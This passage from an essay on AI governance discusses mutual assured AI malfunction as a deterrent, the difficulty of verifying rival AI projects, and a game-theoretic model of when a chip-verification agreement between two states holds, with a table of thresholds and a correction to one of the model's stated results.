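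Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that deterrence could arise without a treaty. A state that feared a rival would dominate it with superintelligence, or lose control of the technology, could sabotage the rival's project. It could start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing. If each side expects the other to do this, neither gains by starting such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, not advocating attacks.

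The sabotage has precedents, though the deterrence has fewer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran. The best-known of these, the Stuxnet virus, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. A state might not notice a secret project until too late, or it might mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one and attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. That would leave a missile attack as the only threat and make the situation dangerously unstable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons,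 so either might doubt that the other would risk a war over a data centre.

Sabotage also conflicts with inspection. A state that expects attacks on its data centres has a reason to bury, scatter and hide them, and an inspector's list of sites would also serve as a list of targets. Iran now makes much the same complaint about inspections of its nuclear sites.

### When a renewed race is penalty enough

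Aarne and Petrie study an agreement with no penalty except its own collapse. The agreement would use AI chips with a secure processor attached, which could prove what a chip had computed or refuse to run forbidden work. If one of two rival states cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each state, and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. Winning is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability p. Cheating does not pay if

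W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

The next table shows how high a cheat's chance of winning can be before the agreement fails.

| Value of winning, W | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% | One in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (W = 1.5) and that the risk is 10 per cent. A state would then cheat only if it expected to win at least 74 per cent of the time. If both states start level and inspectors detect cheating at once, the cheat's chance of winning would be close to 50 per cent, so the agreement would hold. If W is 3, a 10 per cent risk is not enough to deter cheating, however quickly inspectors detect it. Above some level of risk, the agreement holds whatever the cheat's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie give this level as 1/W,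 but their own condition makes it 1 − 1/W, which is two-thirds rather than one-third when W is 3.

The same condition explains why a leader may refuse to join. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. The other state could offer concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08, a side payment of the kind Caparrós and Finus study.

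The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it assigns a value of 0 to both defeat by a rival and a global catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 68 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness, and also that real violations are often small or ambiguous. A government that discovers one secret data centre has to decide whether to end the whole agreement, and may reasonably wonder whether there are other secret centres.

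The best chip design depends on what a cheating state could do before others responded. If chips only report their use, a state that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without limits, which keeps the cheat's lead small. But the resulting race could be sudden and dangerous. If chips block forbidden work, states cannot quickly abandon the agreement, but one that secretly broke the controls might gain a long lead while its rival's chips remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable, unless a few hours of unrestricted computing could be decisive.

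The model has only two players. If a third state could also build the dangerous system, the first two might both have good reason to keep the agreement and still suffer the consequences of the third state's project. They would need a way to bring that state into the agreement or stop its project, and racing each other again would not achieve either.
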